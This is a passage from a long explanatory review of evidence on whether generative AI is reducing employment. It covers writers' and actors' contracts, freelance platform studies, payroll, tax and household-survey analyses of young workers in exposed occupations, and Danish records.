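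AI can't explain the losses up to 2023, when it could not yet produce usable footage, but the tools have improved enormously since then and could have contributed to later losses. The best test would be the number of people who work on each production. If studios are making fewer films and series, every craft should lose work, from carpenters to editors, whereas AI could shrink the visual effects, editing and dubbing teams even if the number of productions held steady. The monthly payroll figures can't distinguish these explanations, because they combine all these crafts with cinema staff and don't include the number of productions. They also miss many dubbing actors, since much of the dubbing of American films into other languages takes place abroad.

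Indirect evidence favours the older explanations, at least for writers and actors. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the screenwriters' union, has fought hard over AI and would have reason to blame it. But in a summary of its 2026 contract, the WGA attributes the shortage of jobs to "industry contraction", which has left more of its members relying on extended health coverage between jobs. During the actors' negotiations that year, two studio sources told a reporter that the use of AI-generated actors was still hypothetical, though studios had an interest in playing down the issue. Neither the WGA's statement nor the studio sources' covers visual effects, where studios can use AI without using AI-generated actors.

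### What the writers' and actors' contracts allow

The writers' contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030, and 90% of the members who voted approved it, according to the WGA (2026). It keeps all the AI protections the union won in 2023 after a 148-day strike. Under those terms a studio can't treat AI output as a script or as source material, so it can't have a model write a poor first draft and then pay a writer the lower rate for a rewrite. Studios must tell writers when material they provide came from AI, and can't require writers to use AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

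The new contract adds a rule that a studio must notify the union in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment to writers, but the rule gives writers no veto and no guaranteed fee.

More than 91% of voting members of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, approved a four-year contract, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The contract treats digital replicas differently from synthetic performers. Digital replicas are computer-generated versions of real actors, who must consent and be paid. Synthetic performers, such as the "AI actress" Tilly Norwood, are not versions of any real actor.

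TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* explains that studios agreed to keep using union actors "overwhelmingly". They may give a synthetic performer a role that a union actor could play, but only if it brings "significant additional value". A producer who wants to do so must notify the union, bargain with it and show that neither a human actor nor a digital replica would do as well. If the two sides can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages greater than an actor's pay for the role. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director, expects the process to take about a month, which could itself deter a producer who has already booked a studio.

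People in the industry had expected the union to ask for a simpler deterrent, a fee equal to what a human actor would have earned, but studios would not accept it. The clause they agreed to leaves "significant additional value" undefined, so its strength will depend on how the first arbitrators interpret it. If they count lower cost as value, the protection will be weak. Crabtree-Ireland's examples of such value are stunts that no human could perform and characters who are themselves artificial.

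Both contracts govern how studios treat the writers and actors they hire or might replace, and restrict the use of AI to do those workers' tasks. They don't cover visual-effects artists or film editors. They also don't require studios to produce more films, so they can't protect writers and actors if viewers leave cinema and television for AI-generated videos online.

### Freelance writers, translators and illustrators

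When a magazine stops buying a freelance illustrator's drawings, its payroll figures stay the same. Challenger, which counts announced job cuts, doesn't record the loss either. Many translators and illustrators are freelancers, which makes them hard to study even though AI can already do much of the work they sell.

The household survey includes the self-employed, but counts anyone who did even one hour of paid work in the survey week as employed. A translator whose commissions fell from 40 hours a week to 10 would still be counted as an employed translator.

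Researchers have studied online freelancing platforms because these record every job and payment. The first well-known study, by Hui and colleagues (2023), compared Upwork freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT affected with those in other occupations, before and after ChatGPT's release. Schaal reports that the affected freelancers had 2% fewer jobs and 5% lower earnings, so their pay per job fell by about 3%.

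Later studies found much larger falls in the number of jobs clients post. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, compared posts for writing and coding with posts for work that relies more on manual skills. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, writing and coding posts had fallen 21% relative to the others. Posts for creating images fell 17% after image generators appeared. Teutloff and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and Losers of Generative AI*, divided posts into 116 narrow skill groups and found that demand for skills AI could replace, including writing and translation, fell 20% to 50% below its expected path. The drop was steepest for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled.

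Some of the gap between 2% and 20% probably arises because the studies count different things. If 100 writers share 100 jobs a month, and clients then post only 80 while 18 writers leave the platform, the remaining 82 have 0.98 jobs each. That is about 2% fewer than before, although the total number of jobs fell by 20%. Broad occupational groups also hide losses in narrower ones, since a "writing" category can include both product descriptions and speeches.

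The platform studies are the strongest evidence that AI takes media work by doing the tasks itself. Within months of the tools' release, demand fell for the kinds of work they could do. However, writers who lose work may start bidding for jobs in the comparison group, which lowers earnings there and makes the effect of AI look smaller. Platforms also attract small, well-defined, one-off jobs, which are the easiest to hand to a chatbot, so the results can't be applied directly to staff writers or to literary translators with regular publishers.

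Hui and colleagues also found that AI hurt higher-skilled freelancers more, the reverse of the pattern in software, where beginners have lost out. Senior developers do more than write code, but a freelance writer usually sells only the finished text. If ChatGPT lets a mediocre writer, or the client, produce something nearly as good as the best writer's work, clients have less reason to pay extra for that writer.

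## Payroll evidence on young workers in exposed occupations

For employees, payroll records come closest to the complete job records that freelancing platforms keep. The latest edition of the payroll study *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), published in August 2026 with data up to June, found no widespread job losses. It did find that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen 19% behind that of people the same age in other occupations. The researchers present this as a description and do not claim to have shown that AI caused it.

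### The firms and workers in the sample

ADP runs payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use only the firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers under 70. This restriction prevents a company's switch to another payroll provider from looking like a mass layoff, but it also excludes every firm that opened or closed in those years.

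Employment in the fixed set of firms grew 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the 3.1% growth in national payrolls, but it fell 3.7% when firms could enter and leave the sample. The sample's total is therefore a poor guide to national employment, and the useful evidence comes from comparing groups within the sample. The sample also has few firms with under ten employees, and only 3.4% of its records come from the information sector.

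ADP matches each job title to a standard occupation, but about 30% of workers have no title on record. Where possible, the researchers fill the gap with a title the same worker had at another date. By June 2026, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations was 12% below its November 2022 level with the filled-in titles and 8% below without them. The least exposed occupations grew either way, so filling in titles affects the size of the finding but not its direction.

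The researchers rank occupations by their Eloundou scores and divide them into fifths. The most exposed fifth includes customer service representatives, accountants, receptionists and software developers, and the least exposed includes cleaners, forklift drivers and plumbers. The fifths contain similar numbers of occupations but different numbers of workers. In November 2022, 57% of the sample's 22- to 25-year-olds worked in the two most exposed fifths. The researchers also sort workers into six age bands, from 22–25 to 50 and over.

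### Where the 19% comes from

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

The table applies those percentages to 1,000 young workers.

| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026, had exposed jobs kept pace |
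|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 570 | 507 | 627 |
| Other three fifths | 430 | 473 | 473 |
| All | 1,000 | 980 | 1,100 |

The 19% shortfall is the gap between 507 actual jobs and a hypothetical 627. That gap of 120 includes jobs that were never created as well as jobs that were lost. Exposed occupations lost 63 jobs, and young workers as a whole lost 20.

Some of the gap may also come from people choosing different work. If the 43 extra workers in less exposed occupations had all taken exposed jobs instead, the gap would be under 4%. That is an extreme case, and total employment in this age group fell about 2%, while it grew in every older group, by as much as 11%.

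People leave this age group within four years, so the comparison is between two almost entirely different sets of people, and the 63 lost jobs don't correspond to 63 dismissals.

The main check on the result is employment among older workers, which rose about 10% for those aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. If customers had stopped needing call centres or accountants, employment should have fallen at every age. Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses have little effect on the total. Employment across all ages grew about 4% in the most exposed fifth, against 6% for the whole sample.

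The gap has widened, but by less than the headlines suggest, because the reported figures come from different methods. Earlier editions reported 13% and then 16%, adjusted for each firm's overall growth or decline. The 19% comes from the simpler calculation above, which gives 15% for July 2025.

The older method now gives weaker results. It compares exposed and unexposed jobs at the same employer, so a firm that cuts all its young staff equally contributes nothing to the estimate. In the first edition, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell 11.7 log points (roughly 11%) relative to the least exposed. After the researchers changed how they match job titles to occupations and added newer data, the estimated fall was 5.3 log points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth remained large, at 12.8 log points. *No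 Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, concedes that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

Young women have fared worse than young men. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, employment of women aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations has shrunk 4.5% a year since November 2022, compared with 2.5% for men. Women are also more likely to work in those occupations (44% against 32%), largely because they hold more of the clerical and customer service jobs.

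### Fewer hires rather than more departures

The researchers count a hire when someone appears on a firm's payroll who was not there the month before, and a separation when someone disappears from it. Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 for all ages and exposure groups. Among young workers, hiring fell further in highly exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, which can explain the employment gap between them. Separations fell at least as much in the highly exposed occupations, so departures can't explain it.

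A group of young workers can shrink even when fewer of them quit or lose their jobs. Suppose an employer has 100 clerks aged 22 to 25. Each year 25 of them turn 26 and another 20 quit or lose their jobs, so it needs 45 recruits to stay at 100. If quits and job losses fall to 15 but it hires only 37 people, the group falls to 97 in a year. After 43 months at that rate, it would be about 10% smaller, close to the 11% in the payroll data.

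The quarterly tax records are less clear. Meng and Chen split the relative fall in young workers' exposed employment into hiring and departures. Weaker hiring accounts for about a fifth of the net flow if they count every hire, and more than three fifths if they count only hires still employed at the end of the quarter, which leaves out the shortest jobs.

A general hiring slowdown could also produce this pattern. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that hiring has slowed overall, which hurts all young people looking for work. The slowdown would hurt exposed occupations most, because many of them require a degree and so recruit people at 22 or later, whereas kitchens and warehouses have often hired their young staff by then. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the same gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. That is a reasonable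 answer, though the figures for the younger group come from a smaller sample and vary more.

Pay has hardly changed, and starting salaries for young recruits show no clear relation to exposure to AI. Lower demand for young workers should have reduced pay, and fewer applicants should have raised it. Flat pay could mean that firms are reluctant to cut their pay scales, or that the two effects cancel out. The records also leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some of the most exposed jobs.

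### Delegated tasks and textbook knowledge

To see whether the way people use AI matters, the researchers used Anthropic's records of Claude conversations. Anthropic classes a conversation as automation when the user hands over the whole task, such as formatting a document, or pastes error messages back until a program works. It classes a conversation as complementary when the user drafts something with the model, asks for an explanation or has it check their work.

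The researchers then compared employment growth across occupations, accounting for automation, complementary use and total use together. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation above average in automation. The difference was about 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for older workers. Complementary use had no clear relation to young workers' employment, but was associated with slightly faster growth, by about 2 points, among those aged 41 to 49.

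The link between automation and lower employment among young workers is the study's best clue that AI is involved, because it is hard to see why high interest rates would single out young workers in occupations where people delegate tasks to Claude. But the measure of how people use Claude is crude. For many occupations it depends on very few conversations, and the March 2025 data put general maintenance workers in the most complementary group alongside chief executives. Dropping occupations with little use gave similar results. With newer usage data, automation was still associated with lower employment, but the results for complementary use were mixed.

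A bigger weakness is that Anthropic collected the data in 2025 and 2026, after most of the gap had opened. A firm with too few junior staff might delegate more work to a model to make up for the shortage, in which case the hiring cuts would have caused the delegation.

The researchers also suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, better than it replaces tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. A new insurance clerk mostly knows the rules for processing a claim, while a colleague with 15 years' experience also knows which claims look wrong even though the paperwork is in order. A language model can learn the written rules from its training data, but it doesn't have the colleague's experience with claims.

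To test this, the researchers had an OpenAI model read about 7,500 job descriptions and score each from 1 to 10 on codified knowledge and on tacit knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and older workers' employment grew faster in those with high tacit scores. However, the result for young workers is no longer significant once the researchers control for the share of graduates in each occupation. They had told the model that codified knowledge is what people learn through formal education, so the score may do little more than identify graduate jobs.

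Young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most relative to the size of their workforce, and fell least in the states that use it least. By region, it fell by 21% in the West and 7% in the South. An effect of AI could produce this pattern, but so could a reversal of pandemic hiring, because the states that use Claude most probably include those where technology companies hired most during the pandemic.

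### Technology firms, interest rates and remote work

The slump in technology hiring is an obvious alternative explanation. The researchers tested it by removing firms in the information sector and computer systems design, and separately by removing all computer occupations. In the full sample, young employment grew 19.3 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. The difference was 16.6 points without technology firms and 19.0 without computer occupations.

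About six sevenths of the gap remains when the technology industry is excluded. That counts against industry-specific explanations, such as over-hiring by software firms or the 2022 change in the tax treatment of developers' pay. Whatever is holding back young developers also seems to affect young receptionists, bank tellers and office clerks.

The researchers then compared occupations that were alike in other respects. The table shows how many percentage points lower employment growth among young workers was in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The first column of figures covers firms with records since 2018, and the second covers the larger set with records since 2021.

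| Allowing for | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

*Looking for the Ladder*, by Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet, challenged the idea that AI is eliminating entry-level jobs. Interest rates are central to the dispute because the Federal Reserve began raising them eight months before ChatGPT appeared. At Iscenko and Curto Millet's suggestion, the researchers they had challenged used estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rate changes. Construction jobs respond strongly and have little exposure to AI, so higher rates should have hurt the less exposed occupations more. Allowing for rate changes barely altered the employment gap between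 more and less exposed occupations, which also kept widening after rates had peaked.

The researchers acknowledge that the test is weaker than it looks. The estimates date from before 2020 and mostly reflect how interest rates affect goods production, so they may miss the effect of the sudden 2022 rate rise on office employers that had expanded while borrowing was cheap.

Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Using online career profiles, Lambert and Schindler found that the fall in the junior share of hiring was due to remote work and that AI exposure explained little more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied their method as closely as they could with ADP records and got the opposite result. The two teams defined "junior" differently, one by the level of the role and the other by age. Neither result settles the question, and firms that went remote may also have been quicker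 to adopt AI.

### Education

Controlling for education narrows the gap most, by half among firms with records since 2018 and by more than two thirds in the larger set, where the remaining gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Which figure is better depends on why education matters. If young graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure, which allows for education, is closer to the truth. If AI harms young graduates because it can do the kind of work that degrees prepare people for, allowing for education removes part of AI's effect, and the larger figure is better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

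The two are also difficult to separate statistically. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth, so there are no low-exposure graduate occupations to compare with the most exposed ones.

Splitting the sample by the share of workers with degrees gives clearer evidence. In occupations where at least 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell whether or not the occupation was highly exposed to AI. In occupations where no more than 30% have degrees, it grew in the least exposed and shrank in the most exposed, and this difference extended to workers up to age 30. The evidence that AI reduced employment is therefore stronger for young clerks without degrees than for young graduates, contrary to the usual account. Young graduates may be facing a weak market for graduates in general.

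### Trends that began before ChatGPT

Employment in exposed occupations was already falling relative to other occupations before ChatGPT came out. In the payroll data, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020, as office workers kept their jobs and others lost theirs. That lead had disappeared by November 2022, and the most exposed fifth has since fallen a further 17 points or so.

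Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the pandemic had caused only a temporary distortion, the decline should have stopped once the two groups were back where they started. Instead it continued for more than three years. This is a good argument against the view that the whole decline is a return to normal.

But in their figures, the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. The loss was 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, or about 5.5 points a year, and has been just under 5 points a year since. The timing therefore gives no particular reason to blame AI, unless the decline would otherwise have stopped in 2022. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that with the broadest set of controls, the decline in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that the earlier losses probably had other causes.

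Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) make a stronger version of this objection in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. They used monthly unemployment-insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups was claiming benefits. This risk began to rise in exposed groups in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. The difference between exposed and unexposed groups moved with the Federal Reserve's interest rate. When Frank and colleagues allowed for that relationship, they found no further effect of exposure after November 2022.

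This is good evidence that AI has not been pushing large numbers of office workers out of their jobs, but it has less bearing on the payroll study's main finding. People have to lose a job to claim unemployment insurance, so the claims data leave out graduates who never found one, and the payroll study found no rise in departures either. The interest-rate result is also hard to interpret, because rates were high for most of the time AI was spreading.

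In more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, people who graduated from 2021 onwards were less likely than earlier graduates to start in exposed occupations. This difference appeared before ChatGPT was released, so AI is unlikely to have caused it initially. The job histories end in December 2024, so they can't show whether AI has made it worse since.

Frank and colleagues also compared graduates by how much of their coursework covered skills that language models have. After ChatGPT's release, those with more of this coursework found jobs faster, and had higher starting pay if they entered highly exposed occupations. If AI had made textbook knowledge less valuable to employers, one would expect the opposite.

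### A smaller gap in national surveys

Because ADP's clients are not a random sample of employers, the researchers compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey of households. In the ADP data, employment of young workers grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the national survey, it grew 2.2 points less, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. Unless the survey is flawed, the national gap in those years was therefore smaller than the gap in the ADP data.

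The Census Bureau changed how it weights responses in 2024 to reflect better estimates of immigration, and it advises against comparing totals across years. Without the weights, the difference rises to 4.7 points, still much smaller than in the ADP data.

In professional, information and financial services combined, the gap was similar in the two sources, at 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the national survey, although the survey's margin of error is wide. The sources differ most in education, health care and public administration, where exposed occupations did slightly worse than unexposed ones in the ADP data but much better in the survey.

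One possible explanation is that some young people who would once have done office work for a bank or a software firm now do it for a hospital or a council. If so, the payroll study is accurate for the employers it covers but overstates job losses among young people as a whole. This is uncertain because the change in survey weights affected the same industries.

More recent household survey data point to a larger national gap than the gap up to 2024. In an updated version of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025), between early 2023 and early 2026 the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9% in the quarter of occupations whose exposure grew most as AI improved, and rose 3% in the quarter whose exposure grew least. Among young workers without a bachelor's degree, the fall was about 15%. This fits the payroll study's finding that exposure matters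 more in jobs that don't require a degree.

### Tax records and firms that adopt AI

Employers' tax records also cover firms that don't use ADP. In the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used these records to follow workers aged 22 to 24 in each industry and state. In the most exposed fifth of industries, their employment fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped. Employment in less exposed industries held steady. The pattern appeared in most sectors of the economy.

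Tucker also found that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but that doesn't mean the jobs came back. The rate is hires divided by employment, so an employer that used to hire 20 people a year for a staff of 100 and now hires 16 for a staff of 80 has the same rate as before, even though its workforce is still smaller.

Hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few employers could have reorganised their work around it, which is a reason for caution about attributing the drop to AI. Managers may have paused hiring because of what they expected AI to do, but it seems at least as likely that they were responding to higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring. Tucker estimates that unexpected interest-rate changes could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment, and finds some signs that the trends shifted around the start of the pandemic.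 Most of the fall remains unexplained, but the unexplained part isn't necessarily due to AI.

A better test would compare changes in junior jobs at firms that use AI and firms that don't. The payroll study can't make this comparison because ADP hides its clients' identities. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger made it using career profiles and job adverts. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), they found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI relative to firms that did not, while senior employment barely changed. The falls were largest in exposed occupations, and employers increasingly removed tasks that AI can do from their adverts for junior staff.

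Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't links the loss of junior jobs to AI more directly than an exposure score can. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, so adopters may differ from other firms in other ways. The Copilot research has the same problem, and one study there found that adopters hired more junior engineers. A Danish study found the same differences between age groups but no link to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI.

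### The triple difference

The most detailed check comes from Meng and Chen, who used both the quarterly tax records and the household survey. Their measure, the triple difference, combines three comparisons: before and after, exposed and other jobs, and young and older workers. It is

change in [ln(young, exposed) − ln(young, other)] − change in [ln(older, exposed) − ln(older, other)]

where each term in round brackets is the number of people employed and "ln" is the natural logarithm. For small changes, a change of −0.10 in a logarithm is roughly a 10% fall.

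Subtracting the change among older workers cancels out any decline in exposed industries that is the same percentage at all ages, and subtracting the change in other industries cancels out any decline among young workers that is equal across industries. The remainder is a disadvantage specific to young workers in exposed industries.

In the tax records, the triple difference between 2022 and the end of 2025 is −0.178, a shortfall of about 16%. The table shows the four changes used to calculate it, and the same changes for the two earlier recessions and the years just after them.

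| Change in log employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 2022 to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Triple difference | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

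In the recent period, young workers lost 0.225 in exposed industries relative to other industries (−0.143 − 0.082), and older workers lost 0.047 (0.023 − 0.069, after rounding). The difference between the two groups is −0.178.

The estimate from the household survey is −0.127 for July 2025 to September 2026, compared with the first ten months of 2022. For this estimate, Meng and Chen compared occupations instead of industries and used slightly different age groups, 22–25 and 30–49. The number of young people in exposed occupations hardly changed. The gap arose because young employment grew in other occupations and older workers gained jobs in exposed ones. The gains among older workers account for about two fifths of the gap.

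The survey result also depends on the method. The −0.127 estimate comes from adding up workers across the country, so occupations with many workers count most. When Meng and Chen gave equal weight to every combination of occupation, state and month, the estimate shrank to −0.020, which is indistinguishable from zero. Equal weighting gives a few young paralegals in Wyoming as much influence as thousands of customer service staff in Texas. It also drops any combination in which the survey found no young workers, because zero has no logarithm. The national total is probably the better guide to youth employment, but a result that changes this much is weak support for the payroll study. The tax records showed a large gap under both methods.

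The sources also differ on when the gap opened. Tucker found a drop immediately after ChatGPT's release, while the household survey showed almost no gap until the middle of 2025 (an estimate of −0.018, too imprecise to rule out a modest gap). An effect that grew as the tools improved would fit the household survey better than the tax records.

Meng and Chen tested in two further ways how unusual the recent gap of −0.178 is. They first calculated the triple difference for 30 three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that began and ended outside the Great Recession. Nearly all the results fell between −0.084 and +0.083, so the recent gap is well outside the normal range. They then shuffled the exposure labels among industries at random. A gap as large as the real one came up about twice in 1,000 tries when they shuffled the labels across the whole economy, but about 12 times in 100 when they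 shuffled them only within broad sectors. Young workers have clearly lost ground in the sectors where exposed industries are common, such as finance and information, but it is much less clear that the most exposed industries within those sectors have done worse than the others.

A gap this large also opened in the recessions, without generative AI. When office employers stop hiring, whatever the reason, young people lose out first because they are the ones looking for their first jobs. The payroll study's main finding, that young workers lost ground in exposed jobs while older ones did not, is therefore not enough to identify AI as the cause.

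The recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 don't show that the recent gap has an ordinary cause, because the whole economy was in trouble then. Since 2022 there has been no recession, employment outside the exposed industries has grown for both age groups, and older workers in exposed industries have roughly kept their numbers. Something has made office employers treat young applicants as they would in a recession, while the rest of the economy kept hiring. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom could have started the gap. They explain less convincingly why it was still widening in 2026, and the case for AI as a cause is strongest for that later widening.

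## Studies that find small effects or none

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard find no link in Denmark between young workers' losses and employers' encouragement of AI. Denmark is the best place to test for such a link, because its statistics office can match what people report about AI at work to official records of their pay and hours.

### Danish records of pay and hours

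Late in 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard sent survey invitations to 115,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists, teachers and office clerks. About 25,000 workers from 7,000 workplaces reported whether they used chatbots at work and whether their employer encouraged it. Statistics Denmark then matched the answers to monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

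The design relies on similar employers having made different choices about chatbots. About 43% of the workers worked for employers that encouraged chatbot use, and 6% for employers that banned it. Characteristics such as a firm's age, size and productivity explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within an occupation. The researchers could therefore compare users with non-users in the same occupation, before and after ChatGPT's release.

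The estimated effect of chatbot use on earnings is close to zero, and the confidence interval rules out an average change of more than 2%. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), ruled out changes of more than 1%. The result was the same for daily users and for users who reported saving more than an hour a day. Chatbot users do earn more than comparable non-users, by about 9% if their employer encourages chatbots and 4% if it does not, but they already earned more before chatbots existed, and the difference barely changed afterwards. Of the users, 97.7% said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

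The effect may be too small to detect, even with a margin of 2%. In the 2025 version, users saved about 3% of their working time on average. If employers had passed on the whole saving as higher pay, the study should have detected it, but it could have missed a rise of 1.5% if they had passed on half.

People's tasks changed more than their pay. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks. At workplaces with active chatbot policies, roughly 18% of users had taken on new tasks, such as reviewing AI output or, for teachers, spotting homework written by AI. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation since November 2022, and the earnings of those who changed grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. People new to an occupation may find chatbots especially useful, so the chatbots may not have caused these moves. But the result shows that the method can detect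 a change.

### Young workers at Danish workplaces that encourage AI

Comparing chatbot users with non-users can't show job losses, because everyone surveyed was working in an exposed occupation in June 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with others. They followed people who had worked at the encouraging workplaces before chatbots arrived, whether or not they later left, and found no change in their hours relative to similar workers elsewhere. They also found no change in total employment at these workplaces relative to others, and could rule out effects above 2%.

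The estimate for young workers is more precise. People aged 22 to 25 held about 8% of jobs in the comparison, and their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. The confidence interval rules out a fall of more than a third of a point due to chatbot encouragement at the workplaces where employers encouraged their use. About 43% of workplaces did so, so encouragement could explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), or less than a quarter of the decline.

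This study provides the most direct evidence that employers' use of AI did not cause most of the early job losses among young workers, at least in Denmark. It has two main weaknesses. Even at workplaces with no chatbot policy, tools or training, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work, so the study compares heavier AI use with lighter use rather than with none. It would also miss a hiring freeze by employers who expected AI to make juniors unnecessary but had not yet adopted it, because junior jobs would then fall both at workplaces that had adopted AI and at those that had not.

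Humlum and Vestergaard accept that such a freeze could have caused the decline, along with changes in the wider economy. They looked for effects spreading beyond the adopters and found little sign of them. The 11 occupations' share of all Danish hours and earnings held steady at 20%, and 99.5% of people who did not use chatbots reported no effect on their pay.

### Exposed workers in the US household survey

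The household survey doesn't record whether a person's employer uses AI, so American researchers using it mostly compare occupations by their exposure to AI. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, reviewed his own study and three others based on the survey and found at most small changes. He also co-wrote the payroll study with two other economists.

The Yale Budget Lab tracks the share of all workers in each occupation. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the share in highly exposed occupations should be falling. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, an article by the researchers, reports that this share held steady for 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and that unemployed people were not increasingly coming from exposed jobs. The mix of occupations changed slightly faster than it had after the arrival of computers and the internet, but the faster change began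 before ChatGPT. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment.

The researchers say their method would detect a large disruption but could miss a small one. The young workers' losses are small by this standard. In the payroll study, the shortfall in exposed occupations came to about 120 jobs for every 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25, who make up about 7% of the workforce. Across the whole economy, that would be less than 1% of jobs, and older workers' gains in the same occupations would offset much of it.

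The results for unemployment are similar. EIG (2025), a report by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found that unemployment had risen 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed workers and 0.94 points among the least exposed. SIEPR extended that analysis into 2026, by which time the rises since 2022 were 0.77 and 0.85 points. Unemployment had still risen less among the most exposed workers, but the gap had almost closed. A delayed effect of AI would produce this pattern, but so would the weakness in finance and technology hiring, whatever its cause.

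*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines unemployment among recent graduates from June to August 2026, when AI use at work may for the first time have been widespread enough to affect them. Their unemployment rate was no higher than usual for the summer and had not risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

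But the comparison with young people without degrees could hide an effect. The payroll study found stronger evidence of harm in exposed jobs that don't require a degree, such as clerical work. If AI hurts both groups, subtracting one from the other removes part of the effect. Recent graduates were also struggling before that summer. Their unemployment rate was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to SIEPR.

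### Fewer young people starting exposed jobs

In a study published in March 2026, the Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI, measured by how people use Claude, with the 30% who had no measured exposure. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment in the exposed group had risen slightly relative to the unexposed group, but by too little to distinguish from zero. Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations was flat.

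Unemployment is a poor measure of what happens to people looking for a first job. The household survey sorts unemployed people by their previous occupation, and someone who has never worked doesn't have one. Many young people who can't find work also go back to school or stop looking, and then no longer count as unemployed.

Because the survey interviews the same people in successive months, Massenkoff and McCrory therefore counted workers aged 22 to 25 who reported a job they had not had the month before. About 2% a month started a job in an unexposed occupation, and this rate held steady. The rate for highly exposed occupations began to fall behind in 2024 and dropped by about half a percentage point. Since ChatGPT's release, it has averaged 14% lower than in 2022. The fall is only just statistically significant, and there was none among workers over 25.

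This matches the payroll study's finding of weaker hiring among the young and comes from an independent source, but it is weak support on its own. The young people who did not start exposed jobs may have stayed in the jobs they had or taken other ones, and surveys often record job changes wrongly. Before ChatGPT, workers in the exposed occupations also earned 47% more than those in the comparison group and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree, so a general slump in graduate hiring could produce the same result.

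### France, Sweden and the cost of dismissing people

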